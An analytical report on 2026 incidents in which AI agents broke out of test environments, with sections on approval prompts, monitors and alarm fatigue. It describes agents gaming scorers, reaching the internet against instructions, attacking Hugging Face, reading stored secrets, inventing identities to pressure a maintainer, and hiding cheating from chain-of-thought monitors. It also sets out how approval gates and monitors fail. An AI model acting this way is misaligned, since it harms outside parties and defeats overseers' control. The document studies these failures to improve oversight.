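Woodward's main objection is sound, because Irregular traces the public disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular did state in its post that the victims had been told, contrary to The Record's complaint that it had not said whether anyone had notified them.

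The dispute over the name also distracts from the open network connection. A fictional target can share a real company's name without causing harm if the network is isolated. Anthropic concedes that more careful checks by either company could have caught the open connection.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the problem back to May.

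The first sign came on May 8, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access. It tried to get online and failed. Over the next few weeks, agents began leaving requests for each other on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team observed both an agent using the message board and instances of the forbidden access.

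The next warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted responders that agents were scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again the next day.

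OpenAI had treated the problem as a software flaw, repaired it, and restarted agents that still had the same habits and many of the same unsolvable tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. But by OpenAI's own account, one team had seen it, and even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. Information inside the organization had not reached the people who could act on it, which is the kind of failure Wiener found behind many hospital injuries.

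The delay also affected the models. The research model responsible for most of the attack had trained during the weeks when it could reach the message board and the internet. After the July repairs, its agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it, and received a positive reward, which makes the same behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

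Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

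METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the week of the attack. It draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, in which the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI's figures support this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

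The investigators also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag. They had inferred this check from the published paper on ExploitGym. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

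OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. The outside account is probably the better guide to the agents' motives because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. However, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI, though it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

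The conditions of the test made an attack much more likely. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, set impossible tasks and allowed some agents far more reasoning than any customer gets. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software of a released product. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the test prompt, so outsiders cannot judge how much a clearer instruction would have helped.

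But the spreadsheet task in May had nothing to do with hacking. The test gave the agents a reason to attack Hugging Face, but their tendency to look for a way around any obstacle came from training. Some form of that tendency would probably have appeared wherever OpenAI ran the model with tools and a task it could not finish. A research prototype was mainly responsible, and customers would not have used it because OpenAI did not plan to release it. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, also took part.

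### Deliberate internet access in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, although its internet connection was deliberate. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had allowed internet access partly so that agents could download tools, and had also switched off the developers' classifiers. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

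AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

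Testers had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected the activity after the fact. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same criticism more broadly, saying that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

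AISI's runs are better evidence of a tendency to go beyond the intended task than Anthropic's, because they allow a comparison between agents that thought they had to and agents that had no need to. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge any other way. In others, the agent went beyond the task even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution, so impossible tasks cannot explain all of the behaviour. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

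### How rare the incidents were

Defenders of these tests can point out that the affected runs were a tiny minority. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But evaluators repeat these tests thousands of times, and a small chance per run grows with repetition. If each run independently has a chance p of causing an incident, then over N runs

Chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, the upper limit that Irregular gives, then 5,000 runs have a 39% chance of causing at least one, and 20,000 runs have an 86% chance. A laboratory that runs such tests before every release should expect an incident sooner or later unless it lowers the chance per run.

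The average also hides large differences. Four of Anthropic's first six affected runs came from one scenario, and the other two came from two different ones. At AISI, where every agent had internet access, the rate across all models was 8%. OpenAI's runs were not independent, because one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others through the message board. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were probably between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total.

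Incidents of this kind can be avoided. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) identifies human failure in building the test environments as the common factor. Much of the remedy takes little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network before every evaluation, to confirm that each challenge has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording still applies if the agent turns out to have internet access, which would make the other wording false.

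### Whether the tests revealed anything useful

A stronger defence is that tests are meant to reveal dangers before release, and these did. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 could be this reckless. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests for this behaviour. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI discovered the rewarded cheating in its training only because it looked for the origins of the attack.

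This is a real benefit, but the people whose systems the models attacked had not agreed to provide it. Anthropic's replication also suggests that evaluators can learn much of the same information in a sealed environment. The simulation is weaker evidence in one respect, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on a real network.

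Milder cases have occurred outside hacking tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described models that had worked around restrictions on live websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the department said Anthropic's two-month delay in reporting it was unacceptable. In another case, Mythos 5 got around a fee for public data while an Anthropic researcher was simply using it for work.

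In the October cases, models that nobody had told to attack anything showed the same persistence during ordinary tasks. Anthropic judges these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, but they make it hard to argue that hacking tests create it from nothing. Anthropic's explanation is that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The tests therefore make an existing tendency more visible and more harmful.

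### What stopping the tests cost

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It restarted internal tests after a short break. External tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by August 31. AISI halted all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI removed ExploitGym from use and did not automatically restart its cyber tests, even the lower-risk ones.

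Suspending a safety test leaves a developer with less evidence for deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. If the company then released a dangerous model that the test would have caught, the suspension would have caused a further failure. No such case has come to light, and a company can avoid one by delaying the release until the tests resume.

The new precautions also affect test results. When a model tries to leave the test environment, Anthropic's monitor blocks the attempt, ends the run and alerts a person. This protects outsiders, but it prevents evaluators from seeing how far the model would have got. If they count the stopped run as a failure to solve the task, they may underestimate the model's capabilities.

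In October, Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Testers can still use an offline copy of a website to see whether a model submits a form when it should not, without the form reaching a real police department. But the copy is less likely to include the kind of flaw that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found and used to run commands on a university's server, because whoever builds the copy would have to know about the flaw first.

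## Approval requests and double checks that reviewers stop reading

An obvious way to keep an agent from going too far is to make it ask a person first. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default. Before it ran a command or changed a file, it showed the user the proposed action and waited for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

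### How approval becomes a habit

Developers often have to answer an agent's approval requests in the middle of other work, and nearly all of these requests are for routine commands. Approving one takes a keystroke, while refusing means working out what is wrong with the command, telling the agent, and waiting for it to try again.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A careful reviewer then spends about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous request. Someone who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 999 times in 1,000 and almost never sees anything go wrong. People in this position learn to stop reading, which is a fairly reasonable response to what they have seen. The log records that a person approved each request, but not whether that person read it.

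An approval request that nobody reads causes a failure only if someone, believing that requests are reviewed, accepts a risk they would otherwise have refused. For example, a manager might let an agent work on a live customer database only because a person has to approve every command.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for targets in pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. According to the summary in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a second experiment, the miss rate rose from 11% to 25% and then to 52% as the targets became rarer. Wolfe and colleagues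 think that each time people correctly decide a picture has no target, they give up a little sooner on the next one, until they stop before they would normally have found a target.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who missed rare targets had often seen them but had already pressed the wrong key. They tested 20 young adults and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 2%. With it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. In later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, however, people kept missing rare items even when they could correct their answers. At an approval gate, a chance to correct an answer also helps only if the action can be delayed or undone, and a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

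The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when half the cases had cancer. An earlier radiology study found no significant effect. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

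Slowing people down does not solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempted remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people where they had not yet looked. Neither eliminated the effect. Planting extra targets did reduce it, but mainly for real targets that resembled the planted ones. Making reviewers wait three seconds before they can click "approve" is therefore unlikely to help much.

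These experiments are only a rough guide to approval prompts, because the reviewer is already looking at the command and the hard part is understanding what it will do.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic tested approval prompts to compare human reviewers with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

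The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
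| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, because automation complacency tends to make people read less carefully when a classifier is also checking.

The table also shows that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. A human reviewer is therefore a weaker backup to the classifier than the 13.6% figure suggests.

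Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

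### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and later announced it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. The company designed the comparison and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose. Developers who could lose a week of their own work would probably read more carefully, but the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people try harder. Real developers may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

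Detection rates also need to be read alongside false alarm rates, since a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The August study doesn't report false alarm rates for the testers or the classifier. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents.

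But the earlier post also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something the user had not authorized. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people reviewing their own work do catch some dangerous requests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

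Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A seriously harmful action was one roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users had chosen their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses manual approval when Claude has access to live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them. The controlled study is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

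### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve a plan before it begins a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single command.

A plan is easier to judge than a single command, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do and how that fits the user's goal. Rejecting a plan can also save time, because the agent has not yet spent an hour on the wrong approach. When the agent asks to run a command mid-task, the user may not remember why it is needed, and refusing it mostly causes delay.

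The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they spot dangerous ones, since many rejections probably mean only that the user wanted a different design. The 3% figure is also ambiguous. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1%. A high approval rate therefore can't by itself prove that nobody is reading, and it took a planted command to show that.

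### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users turn off some of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Permission to run Python is nearly as broad as permission to run anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

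Users can also switch to bypass mode, which removes all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, and 62% of users had tried it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 97% approval rate excludes commands that run without a prompt. If people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they are asked to approve, and a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in bypass mode, where no approval is requested, then approval prompts stop only about 10% of dangerous commands. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on what people use bypass mode for.

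A user in bypass mode is no worse off than one whose agent never had prompts. But a company that did not ask about every command would more likely have asked about a few serious ones than about none. Suppose a developer would have read five important requests a day, but receives 100 and turns them all off. The 95 less important requests then helped cause any disaster that one of the five would have stopped.

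Old workarounds can also return at a bad moment. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, such as the one for Python, so that the classifier can see those commands. But it does not delete the rules, so they apply again as soon as the user switches back to manual approval. A developer who switches back to be careful with a live system may therefore get no prompt for the commands most able to damage it.

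### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and they can usually dismiss a warning with a click. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are correct, for example because the patient already takes both drugs without trouble. Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged about half of the outpatient overrides they examined to be appropriate.

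In 2013, a teenager at a San Francisco hospital took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one because his doctor had entered the dose in the wrong unit. The doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an overdose alert. The hospital's pharmacists were then seeing alerts on nearly half of all orders. The nurse found the number of tablets strange, but a barcode scan showed that it matched the order. The patient had a seizure and survived. The physician Robert Wachter tells the story in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

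The alerts did not cause the original mistake, but a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order before it reached the nurse, and their approval made it look safer than it was. The scanner reassured the nurse further, although it could check only whether the tablets matched the order, not whether the order made sense.

### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

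Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 of these cases (1.0%). In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by stating the dose and asking a colleague to confirm it. The other 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The hospital could therefore have reported very high compliance with the double-check policy, even though the second check was almost never independent.

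Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio for an error with a check versus without one was 0.89, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Results were better when nurses chose to double-check, which they did for 26% of the doses where policy did not require it. Errors in those doses were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, range 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less serious. Nurses may have asked for help when something seemed wrong, and so paid more attention to the answer. Another possible explanation is that more careful nurses both asked for more checks and made fewer errors. The range overlaps a good deal with the one for required checks, so the study does not prove that voluntary checks work better.

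Other studies have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One linked double checks with far fewer errors. In another, a simulation, 33% of nurses working with a double check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those working without one. The simulation had only 43 pairs of nurses, and the difference was not statistically significant. The third measured only how often nurses did the checks. An older and weaker trial, covering 129,234 doses, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 without.

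Koyama and colleagues concluded that too little evidence existed to say that double checks reduce errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, that weak studies are not a reason to abandon the practice, and advised hospitals to use it selectively. These positions are compatible, because most of the studies did not establish whether the second check was independent. They mostly tested the policy of requiring double checks, so an independent check could still be valuable.

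Telling staff to check independently is unlikely to be enough on its own. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, or had no colleague free to help. Some also saw little risk in the particular case. As with Sagan's guards, two nurses may each rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them properly.

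### Asking less often, with better information

Applied to AI agents, the same advice means that a person should see fewer requests and that a larger share of them should matter. A classifier can sort them. If 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest will flag 89 dangerous requests and about 400 harmless ones. The classifier's two rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. A person who reviews only the flagged requests reads about 489 instead of 100,000, and about 18% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%, which is enough to make reading them worthwhile. The other 11 dangerous requests go ahead without review.

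Auto mode instead returns a blocked action to Claude, which usually looks for a safer way to do the task and sometimes asks the user. Auto mode switches to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

Better information should help as well. In a pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Human reviewers need this kind of context too. The command "git reset --hard" looks the same whether it will discard nothing or a day's uncommitted work, so a useful approval prompt would show what will be lost.

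Reviewers who approve a whole plan can't foresee every command that will follow from it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Approving a broad plan can make such an action look authorized. People can therefore set goals and limits, but something still has to check the individual commands.

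### What people still contribute

Removing people from routine approvals would have reduced detection very little in Anthropic's experiment, but the loss could be larger where the right answer depends on facts the classifier does not have. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations and the results of its commands from the classifier to stop Claude from persuading it to make a bad decision. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether Claude looked up that job or made up the number, though the job's owner might know at once. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

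A single classifier can also cause common-cause failures, because an attack that gets past it in one company could work in thousands of others. Auto mode interrupts people less, so they leave agents running for longer. Vorwerck says Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, which gives an undetected mistake more time to spread.

The customers in Vorwerck's account still make the decisions about the kinds of action that are hardest to undo. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when it affects live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads Claude's reviews of his colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they are not a representative sample.

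Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An organization that follows this advice should first remove the old allow-rules, or some of those changes will never reach the reviewer.

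## Monitoring, false alarms and overreliance

Unlike an approval gate, a monitor checks work without pausing it, so it can cover far more activity than people could approve step by step. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an AI monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents. At that volume, even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

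### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that agents take one million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its 1,009 alerts are real. In general,

Share of alerts that are real = hd ÷ (hd + (1 − h)f)

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. When harm is this rare, f matters much more than d to the person reading the alerts. The table applies four different monitors to the same million actions:

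| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the first monitor's alerts takes 84 hours, or more than nine hours for each real one. As with approval requests, reviewers learn to expect nothing wrong and develop alarm fatigue. In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true.

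A less sensitive monitor can prevent more harm because it causes less alarm fatigue. Suppose reviewers who receive 1,009 alerts investigate only half of them properly. On average, they stop 4.5 harmful actions. If they receive 107 alerts from the monitor in the last row and investigate 95% of them properly, they stop between six and seven. These percentages are invented, but an organization can measure how many alerts its own reviewers investigate properly.

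### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital. In 31 days, the monitors in five intensive care units produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each bed.

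Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrical leads, and the software did not use the lead where the signal was strong. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

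Many of the true alarms were useless too. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, after leaving out a patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured this by filming nurses at a children's hospital. The nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more unimportant ones in the previous two hours, though busy periods might explain some of that delay. In a case the American press reported in 2010, several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue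 had contributed to the patient's death.

A missed alarm is an induced failure if staff relied on the monitor instead of making rounds that would have caught the problem. It is not always one, because a patient without a monitor would have had no alarm at all. False alarms can also draw nurses away from patients who need them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms.

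### Automation that is usually right

A monitor with very few false alarms creates a different problem, because people stop checking whether it works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Without practice, they also lose the skills they need to take over, and the cases left to them are the hardest.

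An alarm can spare people from watching constantly, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. She doubted that making operators keep a log would hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this automation complacency in a flight simulator. Volunteers steered, managed fuel and oversaw an automatic system that was supposed to detect engine faults but missed some of them. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 80%. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. Volunteers who watched only the engine system caught nearly all the faults it missed, so the problem arose from dividing attention between tasks. People who oversee AI agents while doing other work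 divide their attention in much the same way.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose written cases with optional advice from an AI model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice throughout and scored 84.9%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The errors misled trained doctors, but the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

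Another 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, found signs of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. It examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, so the software may not explain the whole decline. If the software did cause the decline, this failure would appear only when doctors worked without it.

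Customers who rely on AI monitoring can similarly misjudge what it covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that monitoring can miss problems and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. The system raises alerts for some kinds of request without automatically stopping the conversation, and it does not cover other kinds at all. A developer who removes an approval step because OpenAI monitors its models could end up with less protection than before.

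### Employees who break rules under surveillance

Monitoring can also change the behaviour of the people being watched. Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Stripped of Agency* (2021). Those who were monitored at work were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal equipment. This could be because employers monitor the workplaces where people misbehave most.

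The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They told half of them they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more. Its members also tended to feel less responsible for their own conduct and to see it as the responsibility of whoever was watching. The effect was weaker when people thought they were being treated fairly.

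Monitoring at work can also have the intended effect. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. The software detected specific acts that managers could punish, whereas the surveillance in Thiel's experiment was more general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples and found a correlation of only 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful conduct at work, and essentially no relationship between monitoring and performance. Surveillance probably makes some employees behave worse, but the average effect is small.

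### Training that teaches concealment

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the *chain of thought*, can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if monitors can reliably detect its mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

When developers penalize a model during training for anything bad a monitor finds in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning the cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025. Under strong training pressure, models learned to leave their intentions out of the text and continued to cheat on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes the researchers' warning against forceful attempts to correct bad reasoning.

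The models were already cheating before the penalty, so the penalty did not cause the cheating. It removed the signs of cheating from their reasoning, which could lead a developer to release a model because its reasoning showed none.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, addresses this risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. The graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. Training can therefore discourage a bad action without rewarding the model for hiding the reasoning behind it.

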